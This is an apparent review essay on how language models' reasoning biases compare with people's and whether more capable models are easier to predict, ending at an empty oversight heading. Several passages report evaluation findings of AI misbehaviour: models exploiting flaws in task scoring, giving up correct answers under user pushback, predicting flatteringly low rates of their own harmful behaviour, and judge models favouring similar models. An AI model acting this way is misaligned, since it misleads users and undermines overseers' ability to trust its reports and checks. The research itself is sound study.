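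| Who answered | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (its last version) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models gave the intuitive, wrong answer less than 5% of the time, but only because they could hardly process the questions. GPT-1, for example, answered one of them with "a lot". A model has to process a question fairly well before it can make this kind of mistake. Someone who had studied only the models up to GPT-3 would have expected the next ones to be even more prone to human errors.

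In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023), Hagendorff and Fabi gave GPT-3 a puzzle in which a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. GPT-3 answered that the rice cooker costs $160, but the correct answer is $80. When they removed the "more than" phrase from puzzles like this, leaving simple subtractions, GPT-3 got all of them right. It could do the arithmetic, but it seems to have answered an easier question than the one it was asked, as people often do.

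Written reasoning seems to explain little of the improvement. ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning before answering, but it did nearly as well when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer and no reasoning. The GPT-3.5 version's accuracy stayed about the same, and the GPT-4 version's fell from 95% to 88%. Practice on similar puzzles could also explain the improvement, since a model can recall a method even when the puzzle is new. After GPT-3 had seen seven solved puzzles about doubling, its accuracy on others of that kind rose from 12% to 92%.

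A second test makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. It used 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?", and that can't all be solved by the same method. GPT-3 answered as if the assumption were true 72% of the time, even though it had learned the relevant facts, while the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT identified the false assumption 88% of the time. OpenAI has published too little about ChatGPT's training for outsiders to explain the improvement.

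### Beliefs and preferences

Later studies used a wider range of tasks and got conflicting results. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to twelve models from 2023 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample can tell you, and most of these have a right answer under probability theory. The other six were about preferences.

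In one preference question, a person who has been given $1,000 can take another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the $500. In a separate question, a person who has been given $2,000 must either lose $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Bini and colleagues counted a model's answers as humanlike if it took the certain amount in the first question and gambled in the second, as most people do, and as rational if it took the certain amount both times.

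As models got newer and larger, their beliefs became more rational but their preferences became more humanlike. The table shows the clearest examples.

| Questions answered mostly in this way | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: beliefs, rationally | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude: preferences, like people | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The models here are Gemini 1.0 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, and Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus. Results were less consistent in other families. Meta's largest model, Llama 3 70B, was mostly rational on only five of the ten belief questions. Across all the families, model generation had a statistically reliable effect on humanlike preferences, but the effect of size was too small to be reliable.

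Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding statistical truths, and that training on people's ratings of answers makes the models' preferences more human. Another possible explanation is that the models learned the answers from textbooks, since the questions are famous and the study kept their original wording. Textbooks explain the right answers to the belief questions, but for the preference questions they mostly report what people choose. A model that had learned this material could answer the belief questions correctly and the preference questions as people do, without any change in how it reasons. One of the study's results fits this explanation. When the researchers gave models a summary of the best-known research on human choices between gambles and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell by about 29% and humanlike ones rose by about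 20%.

Memory can't explain everything, because the larger models in the study also did well on a forecasting task with newly generated numbers. Each number was a fixed share of the previous one plus random noise. If the share is 0.2 and the last number was 40, for example, the best forecast of the next is 8. People tend to forecast too high a number in such cases, as if the share were larger, and so did the smaller models. The larger models' forecasts were close to the best possible.

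The larger models still made the human error when they forecast five steps ahead. They also made it when the researchers gave them the formula behind the numbers, which should have made the task easier. Giving people the formula had no effect in the original experiment.

### Reasoning models and gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that some models' preferences had become much more rational too. They asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100. They used only three basic pairs, but presented each as gains or as losses, in either order, and with or without a request for an explanation. Then they correlated each model's pattern of choices with that of an agent that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they have no relationship.

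The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for conversational models, which lack reasoning training, and only 0.14 for people. The figure for people exaggerates how irrational they usually are, because the researchers picked gambles on which people depart from the highest average payoff.

The conversational models were not very humanlike either. No leading model of either type had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices. The conversational models were much more sensitive than people to whether a choice involved gains or losses and to which option came first. In both respects, people were more like the reasoning models.

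This seems to contradict the finding that newer models have more humanlike preferences, partly because the two studies define rationality differently. In the $1,000 and $2,000 questions, the gamble and the certain amount have the same average payoff, so an agent that cares only about average payoff could switch between them, as people do, without making a mistake by its own standard. The models also differ, because Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models. Ge and colleagues found that larger models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and the payoff-maximising agent, so part of the earlier finding also holds in their data.

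When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past results, people's choices became more like those of the payoff-maximising agent, while every leading model's choices became less like the agent's. The change was much smaller for the leading reasoning models, but most of the smaller reasoning models that anyone can download changed a great deal. A model that maximises payoffs when it reads the odds may therefore stop doing so when it has to work them out from past results.

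### Judgment calls at work

In most decisions nobody states the odds. Kraishan used 30 scenarios in which a manager has to make an estimate or a choice, five for each of six human biases. Each scenario came in two versions, which differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. Models chose from a scale of 7 or 11 options, and the score for each scenario was:

score = (average choice with the detail − average choice without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

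In Kraishan's scoring, a positive score means the model's answers shifted in the direction the bias predicts for people. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.16 is a shift of 1.6 options. The table gives the averages over seven models and 12,350 answers.

| Bias | What it means in people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Staying too close to a number they have just seen | +0.16 |
| Availability | Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind | −0.04 |
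| Escalation of commitment | Investing more in a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | Favouring evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Choosing differently when the same facts appear as gains or as losses | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Giving losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 |

Only the scores for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. The loss aversion score is larger, but results varied widely across its five scenarios. Still, the average scores for escalation of commitment, confirmation bias, framing and loss aversion were negative in all seven models, so one company's training probably doesn't explain the direction.

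Reasoning didn't reduce the biases. Reasoning models scored slightly further from zero than comparable models that answered at once, by 0.03 on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scores also didn't reliably move towards zero as a model reasoned for longer.

However, the models did little reasoning. Kraishan allowed them up to 8,192 tokens per answer, but GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120, about the length of a short paragraph, at every setting above zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged between 437 and 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit, but averaged at most about 1,600. The study is good evidence that a little reasoning doesn't remove these biases, but it provides almost no evidence about what a model would do after reasoning for an hour.

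The resource-rational model of anchoring predicts that further thought will reduce the bias. It didn't here, which suggests that the language models picked up anchoring from human text or from their training rather than as a way of saving effort. Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth of the whole effect, but with so few scenarios this could be chance.

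Both this study and the one with gambles tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Framing barely affected their answers when the question gave payoffs and odds, but it shifted their answers in the opposite direction from people's when the question described a manager's decision. The difference must therefore come from the tasks or how the researchers ran them. A likely reason is that a model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble with stated odds, whereas there is no agreed way to solve a manager's dilemma.

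### The beauty contest

The number-guessing game that Mukherjee and Chang gave GPT-4 is a version of what economists call a beauty contest. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who described a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces and win if they match the most popular choice. HSE University, where some of the researchers in a recent study of the game work, explains that readers who pick their own favorites often lose, because they need to predict what others will choose.

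In the usual version of the guessing game, players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others picked at random, the best choice would be about 33, and repeating this reasoning over and over leads to 0. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the game and compared the results with published experiments on people. In the two-thirds version, people picked 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2, according to *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026). Alekseenko's team also tested versions of Llama with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The smallest often picked numbers as high as people's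 or higher, and the largest picked numbers much closer to 0.

The low numbers may show models shedding a human limit, since people usually reason only one or two steps ahead in this game, or they may come from explanations of the game, as GPT-4's answers may. The two-player version is a better test. With two players, the average is halfway between their numbers and the target is always below the average, so the lower of two different numbers wins. If the players pick 20 and 40, for example, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so 20 wins. A player who picks 0 therefore can't lose, whatever the other player does, and economists call such a choice a weakly dominant strategy.

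In an earlier experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of people at conferences on decision-making picked 0, the choice that can't lose. The models picked low numbers, but none of them correctly explained why 0 can't lose. According to Dolan, their explanations relied on what the other player would probably do. Someone who saw only their low numbers would naturally assume that they had understood the game.

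A model that plays close to the equilibrium is also likely to lose against people. If the human average is 36.7, the target is about 24.5. In a large group, a model that picked 22.2 would miss the target by about 2, while a model that picked 2.8, which is closer to the equilibrium, would miss it by about 22. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to play as if their opponents were more sophisticated than human players assume.

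People may play differently when they know they are facing a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people competing for a £3 prize in a three-player game chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. A model's best choice then depends on whether its opponents know it is a model. Most tests don't measure how well models adjust to human opponents because they have models play other models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) instead builds its version of the game from records of real people's choices.

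### Causes, evidence and words

The tasks so far all test for famous biases. Models also differ from people in less well-known judgments, where the models are less likely to have learned the answers from textbooks.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on questions about an effect that either of two independent causes can produce. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it. If you learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because you no longer need it to explain the wet lawn. This is called explaining away, and the researchers measured it as:

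explaining away = P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler off) − P(rain | wet lawn, sprinkler on)

The questions were about the weather, the economy and society, and gave no exact probabilities. People scored only about 0.1, and most models scored much higher. When people didn't know whether the effect had occurred, learning about one cause changed their estimate of the other, even though the researchers had said the causes were independent. Most models avoided this error.

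The first difference may not be a human mistake. Suppose rain and the sprinkler each have a 50% chance of occurring, either is certain to wet the lawn, and nothing else can. If the lawn is wet, rain is certain when the sprinkler was off and 50% likely when it was on, so explaining away, the drop in probability, should be 0.5. If instead each cause wets the lawn only 70% of the time, and something else, such as a neighbour's hose, does so 30% of the time, the correct figure falls to about 0.18. People seemed to allow for unmentioned causes, whereas most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. In the real world, the human assumption is often better. But it doesn't justify the second error, because a hose that runs independently of the rain and the sprinkler wouldn't make those two correlated.

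The models and people agreed more on how to rank the answers. When Dettki and colleagues told the models to reason step by step, some models' rank correlation with people reached about 0.85. An observer could therefore predict fairly well from people's answers which events a model would consider more likely, but would still misjudge how the model responds to a second cause.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In its task, a player can press four buttons, which light up red or green. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to identify the unusual button. Some buttons are unavailable on each turn, and the player doesn't know how many turns are left.

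Each press changes the odds by an amount the player can calculate. At first, every button has a 25% chance of being the unusual one. If a button lights up red on one press, its chance rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. If it lights up green instead, its chance falls to about 6%. A good player keeps track of these odds without forgetting old evidence or clinging to a first impression.

With little reasoning, many models did one or the other. With more reasoning, they used the evidence more accurately and more like skilled human players. People found the right button about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Reasoning helped models much less in choosing which buttons to press, and the best quarter of people remained clearly better at that.

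This result is compatible with the others because people are good at weighing this kind of evidence. Becoming more rational makes a model more humanlike on tasks where people are already close to the right answer, and less humanlike where they are far from it, as with the gambles.

Reading gives the clearest example of models becoming more humanlike and then less so. People read expected words faster, so researchers can compare reading times with the probability a model gave to each word. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that until about 2022, models that predicted the next word more accurately also predicted human reading times better. Since then, further gains in accuracy have made the fit to reading times worse.

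Their explanation is that the models remember too much. A child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model predicts "Tupelo", which many readers wouldn't expect. Models also keep an exact record of the text so far. People stumble over the sentence "The old man the boat" because they first take "man" to be a noun and have to start again. Models predict only slight difficulty, perhaps because they can track several readings at once.

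In several experiments that Oh and Linzen review, reducing a model's access to earlier words made its predictions fit human reading times better, though at least one experiment had the opposite result. Models that train on less text also fit better. These results are some of the best evidence that human limits produce humanlike behaviour, because researchers imposed the limits and the models' behaviour became more human. They also show why learning from human writing needn't make a model humanlike, since the text records the words people chose but not where readers slowed down.

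### Size, training and reasoning time

Newer models usually combine more parameters, different training and more time to reason. Any of these could make a bias disappear, and their effects seem to differ.

The effect of size is hard to isolate because companies often make a small model by compressing a large one. The two Llama 3 models in the study by Bini and colleagues allow a better comparison because they have similar designs and training data but differ in size, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Across sizes, larger models were not consistently less humanlike. They picked less humanlike numbers in the beauty contest and were more rational on belief tasks, but their choices between gambles were closer to those of both people and a payoff-maximising agent.

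Training seems to matter more for gambles. Ge and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had extra training in mathematics or reasoning. The mathematical version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model came much closer to maximising payoffs than the ordinary version. They found the same pattern in a larger Qwen model and in Olmo, whose developers publish its training stages. Later stages of Olmo's training had no consistent effect, so the researchers suspect that the main cause is an early stage in which the model learns from example answers. If so, the models may have learned to calculate average payoffs by imitating worked solutions, and their rational behaviour would come from their training text as much as any bias does.

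Reasoning models also tend to write more before they answer, so comparing these pairs doesn't fully separate the effect of training from that of reasoning time. The best way to isolate reasoning time is to switch reasoning on and off in the same model. When Kraishan did this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the models' biases did not fall. But Dettki and colleagues found that telling models to reason step by step made their causal judgments more consistent, especially when the question included irrelevant text. More reasoning also improved models' use of evidence in the button game.

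Reasoning seems to help most when a question has intermediate results that a model can work out, such as an average payoff or the odds after each press, and less when a model has to judge how much an irrelevant number has influenced it. This would explain most of the disagreement between the studies, but nobody has tested it by giving the same models both kinds of question while varying only how much they reason. Kraishan's study comes closest, but it used few tokens and only one kind of question.

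### Errors that people don't make

A model that stops making a human error has not necessarily become rational. Kraishan's study measured framing, using a manager's choice where wording the outcomes as gains or losses should make no difference. A rational model would score 0, and a typical person would score above 0. The models scored −0.34, which is as far from rational as +0.34. A test that checked only for humanlike bias would have found none.

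Kraishan suggests that companies may have trained their models so hard to avoid human biases that the models now overcorrect. The loss aversion score could partly reflect rational choices, because a model that simply maximised average payoffs would choose less cautiously than people do. The framing score is harder to explain as rational, and the study does not show what caused it. Other benchmarks have found models biased in the same direction as people, so the reversal might depend on these particular scenarios.

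Reasoning can also make a model more rational in one way and less so in another. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that reasoning moved several families of models closer to maximising average payoffs, but also made them more sensitive to attempts to steer them with emotion, either by wording the prompt differently or by altering their internal activity. Someone who tested such a model only on emotionally neutral questions would overestimate how steady its choices are.

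These findings fit better with the idea that machines replace human shortcuts with their own than with the idea that they just drop them. However, most of the studies looked only for errors already known in people.

The newest models in the bias studies, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. The stronger models may behave differently, since the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT reversed a trend that had held across several earlier models.

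## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to predict

Comparing models with people shows which human habits they share, but not how predictable a particular model is, because rationality alone doesn't determine predictability. Studies by several research groups have measured predictability directly. Some found more capable models easier to predict and others found them harder, and much of the difference depends on whether the researchers tried to predict choices or mistakes.

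### Predicting one answer from others

A doctor who thinks a patient has a 20% chance of kidney disease will probably test him if her hospital tests everyone above 10%, and will turn down an even bet that he is ill. Anyone who knows that estimate can predict both choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether language models are predictable in the same way. This is an experimental test of the intentional stance, since a "belief" here is just a number that helps an observer predict what the model will do.

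They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In profiles of patients from a US health survey, the model judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In transcripts of the game Werewolf, it judged whether a certain player was secretly a werewolf.
- In descriptions of social-science experiments, it judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions. Three were about likelihood, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. For twelve of the decisions, they stated a rule, which was a threshold, how much worse one of the two possible mistakes would be than the other, or the terms of a bet.

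They then assumed that the model has a single hidden degree of belief about each case, *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

log odds of yes = α + β × log odds of *z*

The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β from the model's answers to other cases. Together, they determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to choose yes or no. β also measures how sharply the model switches between the two at that point, much as β in inverse planning measures how reliably an agent picks the best action.

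For example, suppose a model switches from no to yes at a belief of 10%, and its belief is 20%. The odds of 20% are 2.25 times the odds of 10%, so the odds that it says yes are 2.25ᵝ to 1. It says yes 69% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 5. The stronger models in the study were closer to the model with a β of 5.

To test the formula, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). The predictions were much worse for weak models, and models that ranked higher on a public measure of capability were generally more predictable. Giving each model two hidden numbers per case instead of one made no noticeable difference.

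Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula on kinds of question it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two of the three kinds of rule and predicted decisions under the third, then did the same with the three domains. R² stayed at roughly 60% to 80% for the most capable models but fell considerably for weaker ones. One reason is that weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms. The strongest models showed little of this inconsistency, just as the leading reasoning models in the study by Ge and colleagues responded similarly to gambles involving gains and losses.

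This is the best evidence so far that a model's actions can become easier to predict as it becomes more capable, but the task favoured that result. Each question concerned a single fact that was either true or false, and most decisions came with a rule. A strong model that follows the rule is easy to predict for that reason alone. The observer had also seen the model's other answers about the same patient or player. Someone with only the patient's profile would first have to guess how the model would interpret it.

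That guess is harder when the model reasons before it answers. In another test, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had written. An observer who knows the case and the model but hasn't read the reasoning is therefore missing some of the information he needs to predict the estimate.

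### Asking a model about itself

For the best models, one stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the model's other answers combined. But models can't forecast their own behaviour as well as they report their beliefs about patients. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared what models say they would do with what they do, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools.

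One evaluation measured how often a model gives up a correct answer in each of several academic subjects when a user objects. A good forecast would identify the subjects in which the model gives way most often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, so its forecast could not tell the subjects apart. The table shows how well different forecasts matched behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

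| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
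| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself therefore seem to rest mostly on a general theory of how AI systems behave. They matched the behaviour of other models almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Given a model's past record, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better forecasts than that model did from the same record. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that their predictions became more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviours about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

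More capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. In the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the forecasts of leading models that had seen the exact questions had a correlation of 0.36 with their behaviour, compared with 0.32 for smaller models. The uncertainty is large enough to hide a small improvement. Training a model on a record of its own behaviour helped it predict that behaviour, but also changed how it behaved, so its predictions partly described the model as it was before training.

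The last row of the table combines behaviours that differ widely in how well they can be predicted from other models. Other models' behaviour was an excellent predictor of when a model would exploit flaws in a task's scoring (a correlation of 0.89), but it did not predict whether agents would follow a policy in one test (−0.09). General experience with AI systems is therefore enough to predict some behaviours, but predicting others requires observing the particular model.

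### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

A wrong answer that a model gives every time is one that people can learn to expect. If its errors change from one attempt to the next, knowing its past mistakes is much less useful. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving the same question to the same model many times, usually at least 30. They use the division into systematic error and variance that Gigerenzer and Brighton applied to heuristics, except that here the variance comes from repeated attempts by one trained model and not from training on different samples. Their main measure is:

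incoherence = variance ÷ (systematic error² + variance)

The table shows how it works for three invented models that estimate a quantity whose true value is 100.

| The model's answers | Systematic error² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 94 and 110, equally often | 4 | 64 | 68 | 94% |
| 99 and 101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

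An observer can predict the first model's error exactly. They can learn that the second model sometimes gives answers that are far too high, but not on which attempts. The third model has the highest incoherence even though it is by far the most accurate.

Hägele and colleagues tested four families of reasoning models from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

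When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4, so making a model think for longer doesn't necessarily make it erratic. The higher incoherence came from attempts that happened to run long, perhaps because the model had not found a convincing way to reach an answer.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) proposes instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one, whatever the model. If so, the result is more about the questions than the models. That matters less for predicting models than for understanding why they fail, because under either explanation an unusually long attempt is a sign that the next attempt may end differently.

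Results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks were more accurate, but systematic error shrank faster with size than variance did, so incoherence rose.

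RobertM (2026) criticized the original conclusions in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointing out that for models in the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. He also objects that the measure has little to do with the usual meaning of incoherence. A model with tiny errors can score close to 100%, like the third model in the table, and a broken program that always gives the same answer scores 0%. In reply, one co-author of the paper agreed that the name was confusing and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI. Another defended the measure, arguing that inconsistent errors are less likely to add up to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the effect of long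 tasks as their most robust finding.

RobertM is right that the ratio does not measure how often a model fails. Together with the error rate, it is still useful for judging how predictable a model's errors are, because it indicates how much of the remaining error an observer could learn to expect. The ratio requires an agreed right answer, which many real tasks lack.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging the answers from 32 attempts cut variance to about 1/32 of its single-attempt level without affecting systematic error. But averaging helps little when an agent acts in the world and cannot undo the action.

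Variance can also affect whether a model finishes a task at all, which makes the outcome harder to predict. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) compared twelve models as tools for medical assessment and ran each one three times. Several were flawless on some runs and failed completely on others, so anyone who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

### What people expect from a few answers

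The largest studies of human forecasters are from 2024, before most reasoning models came out. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models on additions, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a list. They asked people how hard the questions would be, and used the responses to estimate the difficulty of every question on a 0–100 scale.

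The models generally did worse on questions that people expected to be harder, so human judgments of difficulty were useful for predicting average performance, but not for finding questions on which a model was safe to trust. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easiest questions. A model that could add two 50-digit numbers might still fail when told to "Add 3913 and 92", which would be surprising in a person who could do the harder sum.

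Newer models were also less likely to decline to answer, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had declined. When participants checked the models' work, they often accepted errors. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check and participants rarely accepted wrong ones.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a program to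 predict.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a better model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the first is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics. If he then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the first gets no questions wrong because he gives it only arithmetic.

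The researchers used their program to estimate how well people's expectations would fit real models. The fit was better for larger models when mistakes mattered little, but worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing a few good answers. One would expect this if people judge a model as they judge a person, for whom success on a hard question usually implies success on an easier one.

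Both results may be out of date for models that reason before they answer, since reasoning has removed many of the simple failures that surprised people in 2024. A newer study, *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), had 200 people predict the output of a much simpler system, a program that judges the sentiment of a text. When the researchers made the program more random, people predicted its output less accurately but didn't feel that it had become less predictable. Explanations of the output changed how predictable the program felt without making predictions more accurate.

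If the same is true of language models, users may not notice the kind of variance that Hägele and colleagues measured, because a person who asks each question once never sees the answers the model would have given on other attempts.

### Predicting mistakes with other programs

A program can learn from thousands of a model's successes and failures, so it might find patterns that people miss. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained such programs, called assessors, to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They paired each of 41 models with 12 assessors.

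One can score an assessor by taking a question the model got right and one it got wrong, and checking whether the assessor assigned the model a higher chance of success on the first. Guessing would be right half the time. Most assessors did little better, and the best were right about 70% of the time.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions a user could give a model while keeping its accuracy above a chosen level. At 80% accuracy, the best pairs of model and assessor could handle a good share of the questions, but the most accurate model already scored 75% without an assessor. At 90%, the share dropped sharply. The share was also lower on a second set of questions unlike those the assessors were trained on. The best pairs all included one of the more accurate models, but this doesn't show that those models' errors were easier to predict, because those models also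 made fewer errors.

These assessors were simple, and ones that also examine a model's internal activity might do better. Pacchiardi and colleagues had to predict a model's success from the question alone and mostly failed, whereas Smolin and Wilder predicted a strong model's decisions well after seeing its other answers about the same case.

Another way to predict a model's mistakes is to look at those of other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure corrects for this:

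similarity = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For example, suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

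Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026), for example, the models were nearly perfect overall, but models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Many of the errors were in probability calculations or in areas where scientific knowledge is changing, so a geneticist could learn where to expect them.

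Shared errors make a new model easier to predict for someone who has already studied others. They also make it riskier to use one model to find another's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, which was more accurate.

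Errors could become more alike across models while also changing more between attempts, because the two findings concern different parts of the error. Models that learn from similar text can share misconceptions, so one model's misconceptions help to predict another's. But a model that slips in the middle of a long chain of reasoning may not repeat the slip on a second attempt. Errors on short factual questions may therefore become easier to predict as people study more models, while errors on long tasks remain hard to predict.

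### Why rare mistakes are hard to foresee

Greater accuracy by itself makes a model's choices easier to predict but its mistakes harder to find. An observer who knows the right answers can predict that the model will give them, and this works more often with a more accurate model, as it did with the voting agent that ran more trials. But this method fails whenever the model makes a mistake, so the observer needs another way to identify those cases.

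Suppose he has a warning sign that marks 70% of the questions the model will get wrong, but also 30% of those it will get right. On the test described above, it does about as well as the best assessors in PredictaBoard. The table shows what happens if the sign stays equally good while the model improves.

| Model's error rate | Share of questions marked | Share of marked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
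| 30% | 42% | 50% |
| 3% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.3% | 30% | 0.7% |

With the weakest model, the observer finds errors in half the answers he checks. With the strongest, he has to check more than 140 marked answers to find one error, and he still misses three errors in ten. He understands the strongest model no less well, but its errors are so rare that the same warning sign is only weak evidence that any one answer is wrong.

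The warning sign may also become less reliable. Developers tend to train against the failures they know about, as KataGo's developer did with rings of stones, so the remaining failures are more likely to be ones nobody has noticed. If more of the remaining error is variance, people won't be able to tell from the question which attempts will fail. On the other hand, mistakes that several models share are easier to learn about, and a model's reasoning may contain better clues than the question does.

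The gain in predicting choices also appears only when the observer can work out the right answer or, as in Smolin and Wilder's study, has seen what the model concluded about the same case. When the problem is too hard for him and he has no related answers to go on, he is in the position of the novice facing Deep Blue.

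## What this means for human oversight

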